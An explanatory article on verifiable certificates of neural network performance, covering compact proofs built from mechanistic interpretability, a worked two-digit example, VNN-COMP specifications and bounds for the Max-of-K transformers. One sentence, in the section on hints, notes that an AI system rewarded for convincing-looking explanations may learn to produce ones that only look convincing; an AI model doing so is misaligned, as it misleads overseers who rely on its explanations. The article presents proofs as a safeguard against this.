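# Verifiable certificates of neural network performance and what they can establish

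## What a performance certificate is

A performance certificate is a mathematical proof that a particular trained neural network meets a stated bound, for example that it answers at least 95% of a given set of inputs correctly. The proof combines a fixed computation, which takes the network's parameters and returns a figure, with an argument that the true performance of any network of the same design is at least as good as the figure computed for it. Anyone who has checked the argument and rerun the computation can rely on the bound without trusting whoever built the network.

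People usually measure a network by trying it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes, which gives an estimate that depends on the sample. A certificate covers every input in a stated range. But the certified figure is often lower than the real one, sometimes too low to be useful, and computing it can take a very long time. Much of the research in this area is about getting a figure close to the real one with a short computation.

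Most earlier verification work on neural networks proved local robustness, which means that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. A separate branch of theory proves statistical guarantees about the networks a training procedure tends to produce. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead sought to bound how well one trained network does on average over all its inputs. They worked with very small networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and their paper introduced the two-part form of proof.

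### Weights, ReLU, logits and attention

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and a certificate applies to one such set of weights. Two networks can have the same formula, training procedure and level of performance but quite different weights, so proving a bound for one does not prove it for the other.

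Most of the formula consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results. These operations alone can only produce linear functions, so designers add nonlinear steps. The simplest common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Because each ReLU has a different formula on each side of zero, a proof about a network with n ReLUs may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

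A network that chooses among several answers ends by computing a score for each one, called its logit. The answer with the highest logit is the prediction. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

Attention distinguishes transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or, in toy tasks, numbers. At each position, attention computes a raw score for every position it may use. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and attention outputs an average of the information at those positions, weighted by the shares. Raising one position's score lowers the other positions' shares, so a prover cannot analyze each token's contribution separately, which makes the worst case harder to find.

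### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Call the network M. Let D be the input distribution, a statement of which inputs can occur, with which right answers (labels), and how probable each is. Let f be a rule that scores an output against the label. The theorem to prove is

E[ f(label, M(input)) ] ≥ b

where E stands for the average over D and b is the certified bound. If f gives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the accuracy. Other scores fit the same template. When f measures a loss, so that lower is better, the useful statement is an upper bound and the inequality turns round, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out.

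Gross and colleagues split the proof into a computational part, C, and a non-computational part, Q. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument for the following claim:

for every network M′ of the given architecture, C(M′) ≤ E[ f(label, M′(input)) ]

A bound computation C is sound if, for every model M′, C(M′) is a valid lower bound on the performance of M′. Q proves that C is sound, so running C on the weights of M gives a valid lower bound on the performance of M. The bound b is therefore C(M), and nobody has to guess a bound and then try to prove it.

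Q is a proof about every possible network, so it mentions no particular weights and stays short. An argument that included the weights of M would contain millions or billions of numbers, too many for a person to read. Q can also be reused. Gross and colleagues applied each of their bound computations to 151 networks that they had trained from different random starting points. But Q can't rely on some troublesome term being tiny in M, because the term may be large in another network. C therefore has to take the relevant weights into account and return a worse number when they are large.

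In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross, the paper's lead author, said that C is a function written in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and that Q had so far been a pen-and-paper argument. Q could also be written in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

The complete proof of the theorem about M is Q together with a trace, a step-by-step record of C running on M's weights. Q has the same length whatever the weights are. The trace normally has to read the weights at least once, and they take up far more space than any reasonable Q, so Gross and colleagues take the length of the trace as the length of the proof. They measure it by counting floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and working out how the count grows with the size of the network and its input, so a short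 proof is one that a computer can check quickly. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), which certifies networks trained on a problem in algebra, likewise notes that proof length is linear in the program's running time.

### The vacuous certificate and brute force

Two certificates are always available in principle. In the first, C ignores the weights and returns 0. This C is sound because no network has an accuracy below 0%, and its trace is extremely short. But the bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds for every network and so gives no information about this one.

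C can instead use brute force, running the network on every input in D, scoring each output, and returning the average. Q is again trivial because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition, and the bound is exact. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) describes the same approach for a finite dataset as running the network on every datapoint and recording the computation, which takes the most computation. In this sense, an ordinary test score is a brute-force certificate for the test set, and it proves nothing about inputs outside that set.

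The amount of computation brute force requires depends on how many inputs D contains. The smallest networks in the study by Gross and colleagues read four numbers between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Gross told Filan that running them all takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the number of sequences by 64. For networks that read twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, some 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

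Another way to get from one extreme to the other is to run the network on some of the inputs and count all the rest as wrong. If the network gets the chosen inputs right, the bound rises linearly with the number of runs until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross treats this line as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work, places the trivial proof at one corner, brute force at the opposite corner, and proofs that exploit structure in the network between them. A certificate is more interesting the further it lies above the baseline, which depends on the length of the computation and the tightness of the bound. Gross and colleagues express tightness as b divided by the true score.

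### A worked example with two digits

Take a network that reads two digits, x and y, each from 0 to 9. The right answer is "yes" when x + y is at least 10 and "no" otherwise, and all 100 pairs are equally likely. The network computes

x + y − 9.5 + 0.08 · max(0, x − y)

and answers "yes" when the result is positive. The result plays the part of the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The last term is a ReLU applied to x − y, with a coefficient of 0.08.

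Without the ReLU term, the network would make no errors, because x + y − 9.5 is at least 0.5 when the sum is 10 or more and at most −0.5 otherwise. The ReLU term pushes the result towards "yes" when x is larger than y, but it is large enough to turn a correct "no" into a "yes" only when the sum is 9. The result is −0.5 + 0.72 = 0.22 at (9,0) and −0.5 + 0.56 = 0.06 at (8,1). Both are positive, so both answers are wrong. At (7,2) the result is −0.10, so the answer is right. A brute-force check of all 100 pairs finds only these two errors, so the accuracy is 98%.

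A shorter method groups the pairs by their sum. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and pairs with the same sum differ only in the ReLU term. The method uses the worst-case value of that term instead of computing it for each pair. When the right answer is "no", a larger term pushes the network towards the wrong answer, so max(0, x − y) is set to 9, its largest value for any two digits, which adds 0.72. When the right answer is "yes", the worst case is the smallest value, 0. If the network would still answer correctly, every pair with that sum is certified.

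| Sum x + y | Number of pairs | Result in the worst case | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 45 | from −8.78 to −0.78 | yes |
| 9 | 10 | 0.22 | no |
| 10 to 18 | 45 | from 0.5 to 8.5 | yes |

Only the ten pairs with x + y = 9 fail the check, so the certified bound is 90%. This required checking 19 sums instead of 100 pairs. On the baseline, 19 runs of the network would have certified 19%. The reduction is greater for larger problems. For example, numbers from 0 to 999 make a million pairs but only 1,999 sums.

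The bound is lower than the true value because eight of the ten uncertified pairs are correct. The check used a difference of 9 for all ten, but only (9,0) has that difference. A relaxation replaces a problem with a simpler one whose worst case is at least as bad, and this one ignores how the size of the ReLU term depends on the pair. The tightness of the bound is 90/98, or about 0.92. A failed check is not evidence of a mistake, because soundness guarantees only that the pairs that pass are correct. The 90% bound therefore does not imply that the network makes ten errors.

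So far this is an argument about one network. To turn it into the C and Q form, let the coefficient be any number c ≥ 0 in place of 0.08. The bound computation C does the following:

1. For each sum s from 0 to 9, test whether s − 9.5 + 9c ≤ 0.
2. For each sum s from 10 to 18, test whether s − 9.5 > 0.
3. Add up the numbers of pairs belonging to the sums that passed, and divide by 100.

Q is now brief. For any two digits, max(0, x − y) lies between 0 and 9. Since c is not negative, c · max(0, x − y) lies between 0 and 9c. If a sum of 9 or less passes its test, the network's result is zero or below for every pair with that sum, and it answers "no", correctly. If a sum of 10 or more passes, the result is positive for every such pair, and it answers "yes", correctly. So C counts only pairs that the network gets right, and its output cannot exceed the true accuracy. The number 0.08 appears nowhere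 in this argument. It enters when somebody runs C, and the trace of that run is 19 lines of arithmetic. (The arithmetic here is exact. Real networks run on rounded numbers, which opens a small gap that a complete proof has to close.)

The same C and Q thus certify a whole family of networks, though not equally well:

| Coefficient c | True accuracy | Certified bound C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
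| 0.08 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 81% |
| 1 | 85% | 46% |

As the coefficient grows, the part that C handles crudely matters more, and the bound falls much faster than the accuracy does.

Without the condition c ≥ 0, C would be unsound. With c = −1, the three steps above would return 100%, yet at (9,1) the network computes 10 − 9.5 − 8 = −7.5 and wrongly answers "no". Q does not cover negative c, because the ReLU term then lowers the output. To make C sound for every c, we can have it compare 0 with 9c and use the larger value for sums up to 9 and the smaller for the rest.

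### Why a bound computation can accept a hint it does not trust

The digits example required little insight into the network. For larger networks, a short computation that gives a good bound usually has to use some fact about how the network works, and finding that fact can be far harder than using it. The verifier, the program that computes the bound, may therefore take extra information as input. Wu and colleagues give theirs the weights, a description of the algebraic task, and a string that encodes an interpretation of the network. They require the output to be a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever the string contains.

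Proving that a number is not prime works the same way. To convince others that 8,051 is not prime, someone can offer 83 as a hint, and one division confirms that 8,051 = 83 × 97. If the hint had been 81, the division would have left a remainder without showing whether 8,051 is prime. A bad hint can waste a little time, but it can't lead the checker to conclude that a prime number is not prime.

In the digits example, a hint could be a list of sums. C would run the network on every pair with a listed sum and apply the quick test to each of the other sums. The hint "9" takes 18 quick tests and 10 runs, 28 steps in all, and raises the certified bound from 90% to the exact figure of 98%. With the hint "3", C does 18 tests and 4 runs, and the bound stays at 90%. No list can produce a figure above 98%, because C counts a pair only if it has passed a run or a sound test.

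Now suppose that the hint is a factual claim, "max(0, x − y) is never more than 5", and that C uses it without checking. The worst case for a sum of 9 becomes −0.5 + 0.40 = −0.10, all 19 sums pass, and C returns an accuracy of 100% for a network that makes two mistakes. The computation no longer proves anything, because it relies on a false premise. To use such a claim safely, C would have to check it first (the pair (9,0) refutes it) and use 9 as the bound if the check failed. Wu and colleagues give the extreme case, where the hint could simply be a claim that the accuracy is higher than it is, if the verifier accepted the hint without checking.

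The verifier can use an interpretation without assuming it is true, because it measures the interpretation's error. It builds an idealised network that works exactly as the interpretation describes, computes that network's margins, and then bounds how far the real network's logits can deviate from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct only if the input's margin is larger than the possible deviation. When the interpretation is false, the deviations tend to be large, so few or no inputs qualify and the lower bound on accuracy falls towards zero.

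A hint can come from a person, a search program or an AI system trained to produce hints, because soundness does not depend on the hint's source. Gross told Filan that this was one of his reasons for working with proofs. An AI system rewarded for explanations that look convincing may learn to produce ones that only look convincing, but it cannot fake a short proof of a tight bound.

Reported proof lengths exclude the time spent studying the network or computing the hint. When Gross calls a proof compact, he means only that it is quick to check. In one approach he described, the hint comes from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break down the first one's internal activity into separate features. Preparing the crosscoder involves running the original network on the entire dataset, which is the computation that a compact proof is meant to avoid. Whoever produces the certificate must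 still run that computation, though the person checking it does not.

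## Which properties can be certified

A certificate can bound scores f other than accuracy, and most verification work proves properties that involve no average. Many examples come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on its latest edition, describes benchmarks from aircraft maintenance, databases, power grids and drone control. Each benchmark pairs trained networks with specifications, which are precise mathematical statements of the properties to be certified.

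The table sorts the properties by logical form. M(x) is the network's output for input x, R is a set of inputs or states, and S is a set of acceptable outputs.

| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a distribution | E[ f(label, M(x)) ] ≥ b | accuracy at picking the largest of four numbers |
| Every input in a region | for all x in R, M(x) is in S | an estimate of an engine's remaining life stays in the expected range |
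| Relation between runs | for all x ≤ x′, M(x) ≤ M(x′) | an estimated count of database rows rises with the input |
| Network in a control loop | for all s in R, V(next(s, M(s))) < V(s) | a controller steers a quadrotor back to a steady state |

### Averages over a distribution

Accuracy ignores how confident a network is. Log-loss takes confidence into account: it is minus the logarithm of the share that softmax gives to the right answer, so lower is better. In terms of the logits ℓ, it is

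log-loss = log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ − ℓ_right)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The margin, which decides whether a prediction is correct, depends on the same differences ℓᵢ − ℓ_right, and Gross and colleagues point out that a computation that already bounds them can bound either score. Some of their faster computations would need an addition. They give up on inputs whose two largest numbers are too close together and count them all as wrong. For accuracy this is safe, because an input can't cost more than one mistake. But log-loss has no maximum, so the computation would have to find a real bound for those inputs.

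An upper bound on accuracy proves that a network makes at least a certain number of mistakes. Gross and colleagues give both lower and upper bounds in most of their theorems, and they write that swapping minimum and maximum in most of the others would yield upper bounds. In the two-digit example, the swap means using the best case of the ReLU term for each sum instead of the worst. All 19 sums then pass, so the upper bound is 100%. Together, the two computations place the accuracy, which is actually 98%, between 90% and 100%.

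Two-sided bounds are also useful for rare failures. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid collisions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that such a network breaks a rule against advising "clear of conflict". The method divides the inputs into regions and drops those smaller than 10⁻⁵. The gap between the two bounds is the probability of the inputs left undecided.

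### Every input in a region

A statement about every input in a region involves no probabilities, and one counterexample makes it false, however rare that input is. Local robustness is a statement of this kind, where the region R contains every x whose entries each differ from those of a given input x₀ by at most ε, and S contains the outputs in which the right answer for x₀ has the highest logit. One VNN-COMP benchmark applies this property to small transformers that recognise images. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and ε is 1/255, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

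The same form covers "if-then" rules. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken in flight. The rule for these networks requires the estimate to lie in an expected range if certain readings lie in given ranges. The company also specified robustness properties, in which between 2 and 16 of the readings may vary by 5% to 40%. A database benchmark bounds prediction error similarly. It lists pairs of intervals, and any input from the first interval of a pair must give an output in the second.

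In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run a grid, given the demand for electricity. The prediction should satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- The power arriving at each node equals the power leaving it.
- No transmission line carries more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Voltages stay within theirs.

Approximate predictions rarely satisfy all of these exactly, so the specification limits the worst violation for any demand close to a known case. Computing a violation requires sines and cosines, which the competition's specification language lacks. The benchmark therefore adds the calculation to the network as extra layers. The enlarged network outputs the size of the violation, so the specification only has to compare that number with a threshold.

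### From regions to averages, and to other distributions

Bounds for separate regions can be combined into a bound on the average. Suppose that a computation divides all possible inputs into regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and finds for each region a score bⱼ that every input in the region reaches. Then

E[ f(label, M(x)) ] ≥ P(R₁)·b₁ + P(R₂)·b₂ + …

where P(Rⱼ) is the probability that an input falls in region Rⱼ. The scores bⱼ don't depend on these probabilities. If inputs start to arrive with different frequencies, only the probabilities change, and nobody has to analyse the network again. Gross and colleagues can extend their bound computations to other distributions in this way, because one part of each computation bounds the score on a group of inputs and a separate, much simpler part averages over the groups.

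In the two-digit example, the regions are the 19 possible sums. The score is 1 for every sum except 9, where it is 0. So under any distribution of digit pairs,

accuracy ≥ 1 − P(x + y = 9)

This gives 90% when all 100 pairs are equally likely and 1 − 1/19, or about 94.7%, when all 19 sums are equally likely.

The average alone would not support these conclusions. Suppose that users only enter doubles, (0,0), (1,1) and so on up to (9,9). Their sums are all even, so none is 9, and the region-by-region certificate guarantees 100% accuracy. An average accuracy of at least 90% over all 100 pairs guarantees nothing here, because the network may be wrong on up to ten pairs, and those could be the ten doubles.

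This also gives some protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs. The guarantee is then the lowest bⱼ, because the adversary can stay in the worst region. In the example it is 0%, which is correct because an adversary could enter (9,0) every time. But the bound can be much too pessimistic. If users enter only pairs that add up to 9, all equally likely, the network gets 80% right, but the certificate still guarantees only 0%. Gross and colleagues warn that a bound may become poor when the new distribution is far from the one the computation was designed for, because the computation may have devoted too little work to the inputs that now matter.

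The transfer works only if each bⱼ holds for every input in its region. An average over the region is not enough, because the new distribution may put more weight on the region's worst inputs. The new inputs must also belong to the regions, and their correct answers must be the same as before. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the regions cover all 64⁴ valid sequences. Training used fewer than 2.5% of these, so the certificate also covers the more than 97.5% that were not used in training.

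Nobody can divide all possible photographs into a manageable number of regions, so researchers usually draw a small region around each image in a test set and report the share of images whose region they could certify. One network in VNN-COMP classifies 83.54% of its test images correctly, and its certified share is 66.04% for regions of radius ε = 2/255. That share is an average over the test images, so a new photograph needs its own proof.

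### Relations between runs

Some requirements compare two outputs. Before a database runs a query, it estimates the query's cardinality, the number of rows that the query will return. Widening the range of a search can't reduce the number of matching rows, so the estimate should never fall when the input grows:

for all x ≤ x′, M(x) ≤ M(x′)

Monotonicity compares the network's outputs at two inputs, x and x′. Since both inputs vary, the proof has to consider two runs of the network at once. Collins Aerospace uses a local version for its estimates of remaining life, in which the input shifts by 5% to 20% from one given point. The network's output at that point is known, so a verifier can treat the local version as a property of every input in a region.

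Equivalence compares two networks:

for all x in R, |M₁(x) − M₂(x)| ≤ δ

A bound on the difference between two networks' outputs is useful when an engineer retrains a network M₁, or stores its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), and wants to know whether the resulting network M₂ behaves differently. A certificate for M₁ can then carry over to M₂. If no logit differs by more than δ, no margin differs by more than 2δ, so M₂ gives the right answer wherever M₁ has a margin above 2δ. Wu and colleagues' verifier uses the same idea to compare a network with an idealised version of it.

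Fairness can take this form too. One common definition requires the same decision for any two people whose data differ only in a protected attribute such as sex:

for all x and x′ that differ only in that attribute, M(x) = M(x′)

Ladner and colleagues mention that NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, handles fairness, although none of the benchmarks that they describe tests it.

### A network inside a control loop

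When a network controls a machine, each output affects the network's next input. The specification therefore has to include the machine's dynamics, a function next(s, u) that gives the new state when the machine is in state s and receives the command u.

Lyapunov stability is a way to prove something about the whole future by examining a single step. It uses a function V that gives each state a number, rather like an energy, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Suppose that

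V(next(s, M(s))) < V(s) for every s with 0 < V(s) < c

If the machine starts in a state where V is below c, V stays below c because it falls at every step, and under mild conditions the machine settles at the target. The proof only has to cover one step from each state in a region, so it again means proving a statement about every input in a region.

VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this kind for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in two dimensions. Its designers trained a controller together with V, and each specification covers a ring of states where V is between two randomly chosen values. The quadrotor's equations contain trigonometric functions, so they replaced the equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to the controller combined with this imitation. Extending the proof to the original equations would also require a bound on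 the imitation's error.

Other specifications cover the machine's behavior over a fixed time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks from a sister competition for such systems. In one of them, a network controls a car's acceleration while the car ahead brakes. For the next 5 seconds, the gap between the cars must be at least 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the car behind. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the property covers 50 consecutive decisions. In another, a quadrotor that starts at any height between −0.4 and 0.4 must reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. Neither property covers what happens after those 5 seconds, but proving them doesn't require finding a function V, which can be the hardest part of a Lyapunov proof.

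### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Verifiers need specifications in a common format, and VNN-COMP uses one called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB specification describes a counterexample to the property. To certify that an estimate stays between 10 and 20 for all inputs in R, the user asks for an input in R whose estimate is below 10 or above 20. The property is false if the verifier finds such an input, and it holds if the verifier proves that none exists.

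Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single run of one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then can't reuse its results about one copy for the other, and that it checks a different file from the one people will run.

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers, announced version 2.0 in December 2025, and the 2026 competition was the first to use it. A specification can now declare:

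- several networks, or several runs of one network
- networks with several inputs and outputs, such as an image together with data about it
- values inside the network, in its hidden layers
- the type of number that the network computes with

The declaration "equal-to" marks two runs of the same network, as monotonicity requires. "Isomorphic-to" marks two networks with the same structure but different weights, as after retraining. Either declaration lets the verifier transfer bounds from one run to the other. Version 2.0 also adds a formal grammar and an exact definition of what each specification means, which version 1.0 lacked. Many verifiers treat a network's rounded arithmetic as exact, and they may now do so only if the specification declares its numbers as "real".

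Four of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition exist only in the new format, including one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, both based on *ACAS Xu*. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations have stayed the same. Either way, version 2.0 offers only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its extra layers. It also cannot express an average, because checking any specification means determining whether a counterexample exists. To bound an average, a user has to certify regions one by one and add up their probabilities separately.

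### Inputs, outputs and correctness as formulas

Certifying any of these properties requires formulas for which inputs count, how the outputs follow from them, and which outputs are correct. The network itself provides the formula for the outputs. The other two are easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. There is no formula for what a photograph shows, so local robustness substitutes the assumption that a person's label for one image is also correct for every image within ε of it. For many of the things people want from a language model, such as honesty, nobody has yet found even a substitute.

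A formal property that stands in for the intended one can miss some of the cases that matter. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the network has to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The benchmark's designers took sentences that ask this, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn them all into lists of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each sentence and its rewordings. The property is that the network classifies every point in the box as such a question. A wording that the designers did not generate may fall outside every box, and then the certificate doesn't cover it.

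In a control loop, the formulas also have to describe what people do. In one benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. The specification lists a few accelerations the pilot may choose after each piece of advice. Some verifiers can't handle every combination of choices, so the organisers also allowed two simpler versions, in which the pilot always takes either the middle option or the worst one. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the verifier CORA proved the property with the middle option and found a violation with the worst, although only the formula for the pilot differed. Neither version covers a pilot who ignores the advice.

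## Certificates built from an account of how a network works

Gross and colleagues chose the task of picking the largest of four numbers, which they call Max-of-K, as the simplest setting in which to ask whether anyone can reason formally about a network's behavior with less computation than running it on every input. The specification for this task is complete, so only a proof is needed. They found that such reasoning is possible if the prover knows roughly how the network arrives at its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out from the weights, reverse-engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand.

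The team trained 151 networks on sequences of four numbers. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of all such sequences. The team wrote 102 bound computations for these networks, and their lengths vary widely.

### Three paths from the input to the answer

The networks are transformers with one layer and a single attention head, which means that they compute only one set of attention shares. They have no ReLUs. Each network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and gives its answer at the last position. So little happens in between that we can write out the logit of any possible answer a:

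logit(a) = Σᵢ shareᵢ · [ copy(tᵢ, a) + place(i, a) ] + direct(q, a)

Here tᵢ is the number at position i, and q is the number at the last position. The formula combines three paths through the network:

- The attention-choosing path, or QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), sets the shares. Position i gets a raw score attend(q, tᵢ), plus a small amount that depends on the position, and softmax turns the four scores into shares.
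- The copying path, or OV circuit (for "output" and "value"), determines what attention to a number does to the answer. Full attention to tᵢ would add copy(tᵢ, a) to the logit of a, and the position would add place(i, a).
- The direct path takes the last number straight to the output without going through attention.

Attend, copy and direct are tables with 64 × 64 entries each, and two small tables hold the effects of position. Multiplying the network's weight matrices together produces all five. Together they contain 12,800 numbers and, apart from rounding, determine the network's output exactly for every sequence.

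### How the networks pick the largest number

Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm from one network's tables and then checked that the others follow the same pattern. The raw scores in the attend table hardly depend on q, and they rise steadily, by an average of 1.24 each time the number receiving attention increases by 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the largest number in a sequence is 40 and the next largest is 37, the 37 gets about one forty-first as much attention as the 40.

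In the copy table, the largest entry in each row is normally the one for the number itself, which is about 22 higher than the others on average. Attention to a 40 therefore raises the logit for 40 more than any other. The pattern fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, as in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the position effects are small. The networks therefore work mostly by attending to the largest number and copying it to the output.

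### Worst-case ablation

Researchers usually test such an account by ablation. They remove or overwrite the parts of the network that the account treats as unimportant and check whether the network still performs well. When Gross and colleagues set the position effects on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This supports the account, but it does not prove anything about the original networks, in which those effects are not zero.

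Worst-case ablation, also called pessimal ablation, replaces the unimportant part with whichever of its possible values does the most damage. If the answer is still right, it is also right with the actual value. In the two-digit example, this meant setting a term that lies between 0 and 9 to 9. Finding the exact worst case for every input would take more work than running the network, so a bound computation groups inputs and uses one worst case for each group. Larger groups make the proof shorter, but their inputs have less in common, so the worst case is further from what the network does on most of them.

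An account of how the network works helps in choosing the groups and deciding which parts to overwrite. If the account is wrong, the bound may be lower but is still sound, as with any wrong hint.

### The cubic proof

The crudest worst-case assumption is that all attention goes to the most harmful number in the sequence. A proof based on it is sound but gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because a network that ignored the largest number would get every answer wrong. A useful proof has to account for the limit on how much attention harmful numbers can take from the largest one.

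Gross and colleagues test only pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest number m, the last number q, and one other number s smaller than m. The sequence (10, 20, 50, 50) is not pure, but (10, 10, 50, 50) and (20, 20, 50, 50) are. Position effects aside, a network that gets both pure sequences right must also get (10, 20, 50, 50) right.

A short calculation shows why. Fix m, q and some wrong answer a. For any number t, let v(t) = copy(t, a) − copy(t, m), which is how far attention to t favors a over m. Let w(t) be the exponential of t's raw score, so that the attention share of a position is its w divided by the sum of all four. Let k = direct(q, a) − direct(q, m). The logit of m is higher than the logit of a when

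[ w(t₁)·v(t₁) + … + w(t₄)·v(t₄) ] / [ w(t₁) + … + w(t₄) ] + k < 0

The denominator is positive, so we can multiply by it:

w(t₁)·(v(t₁) + k) + … + w(t₄)·(v(t₄) + k) < 0

Each position now contributes its own term, and unlike the shares, the terms do not affect each other. Among the numbers below m in the sequence, one has the largest value of w·(v + k). Replacing the other numbers below m with that one cannot decrease the sum, and it produces a pure sequence. So if the network fails on a mixed sequence, it also fails on one of the corresponding pure ones. Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax.

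The order of the numbers matters a little because of position effects. Gross and colleagues prove that checking two orders of each pure sequence is enough, one with the copies of s in the positions that attract the most attention and one with them in the positions that attract the least. For the place table, the computation assumes that the most harmful position gets all the attention, which weakens the certificate only slightly because the entries are small.

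The bound computation then has four steps:

1. Multiply out the five tables.
2. For every m, every q and every count c of smaller numbers among the first three positions, go through all s below m. Test the pure sequence with c copies of s, in both orders.
3. If n values of s pass, count as correct all sequences in which the c smaller numbers come from those n values. There are n^c ways to choose the numbers, times the number of ways to place them.
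4. Add up the counts and divide by 64⁴.

Suppose m and q are both 50 and c is 2. There are 50 smaller numbers, so step 2 makes 50 tests. If 48 of them succeed, step 3 counts 3 · 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500 sequences as correct. Altogether, the computation makes about 179,000 tests for 16.8 million sequences. Each test also takes little compute, since it only looks up table entries and computes a softmax over four positions.

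The number of tests grows with the cube of the number of possible values, because m, q and s each range over all of them. For brute force, the exponent is the length of the sequence instead of three. Gross told Filan that this first reduction takes surprisingly little insight, because it requires knowing only that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and everything else can be an error term.

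The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 95.3% across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. This is 4.6 points below their actual accuracy, partly because the proof uses a shortcut to reduce the computation its tests need. The shortcut uses the most harmful wrong answer for the direct path and for each attended number separately, although the network errs only if a single wrong answer beats the right one.

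### Proofs shorter than cubic

Gross described to Filan how he looks for a shorter proof. He first sets a limit on the computation, for example that it may grow only with the square of the number of possible values. Then he asks, for each part of the network, which differences between inputs the computation can still track within that limit. A quadratic limit rules out checking every combination of m, q and s.

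The sub-cubic proofs therefore treat all sufficiently small values of s together. They fix a gap g and replace every number up to m − g with an imaginary one that combines the most harmful attention score and the most harmful copying effect among them, which may come from different numbers. If the network passes this test, the computation counts as correct all sequences whose smaller numbers are at least g below m, and counts the others as wrong.

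The interpretation explains why a small gap is enough. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, full attention to a smaller number would typically favor the worst wrong answer by about 43, while copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. A number just below the largest gets about a third of the attention, which reduces the wrong answer's advantage to about 13. That advantage falls to about 1.1 for a number 3 below the largest and about 0.3 for a number 4 below. Most of the gaps they use are between 1 and 5.

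The table of gaps is also a hint. Gross and colleagues report that computing it in their straightforward way takes longer than the brute-force proof, though they expect the computation would be easy to speed up. The sub-cubic certificates are therefore quick to check but currently slower to produce than an exact answer.

The computation can also save work by replacing tables with simpler ones. A table has rank one if each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 128 numbers describe all 4,096 entries. The attend table is very close to rank one. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a table into rank-one pieces ordered by size, gives a first piece about 620 times as large as the second. The computation can use the first piece exactly and add a worst-case bound on the rest as an error term, without multiplying out the full table. It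 can treat the direct path the same way.

Filan asked what was wrong with multiplying the matrices, since that takes much less compute than running the network on every input. Gross agreed that this is computationally feasible even for large networks. He is concerned about the nonlinear steps between the matrices in larger networks, because they multiply the number of cases.

The two simplest proofs are the brute-force proof and the cubic proof. The other 100 are sub-cubic. Each combines one of ten ways of bounding the leftover attention with one of five ways of handling the direct path, either with or without the mean+diff trick.

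### The mean+diff trick

Suppose a margin is the sum of two parts, f(x, y) and g(y, z), and the computation must find a lower bound on it for all x, y and z. If each variable has 64 possible values, checking every combination takes 64³ = 262,144 sums. Minimising f and g separately takes much less work, but it allows y to take different values in f and g, which can't happen in the network.

The trick applies when f depends strongly on y but only weakly on x. Let f̄(y) be the average of f(x, y) over x. Then

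min [ f(x, y) + g(y, z) ] ≥ min [ f̄(y) + g(y, z) ] + min [ f(x, y) − f̄(y) ]

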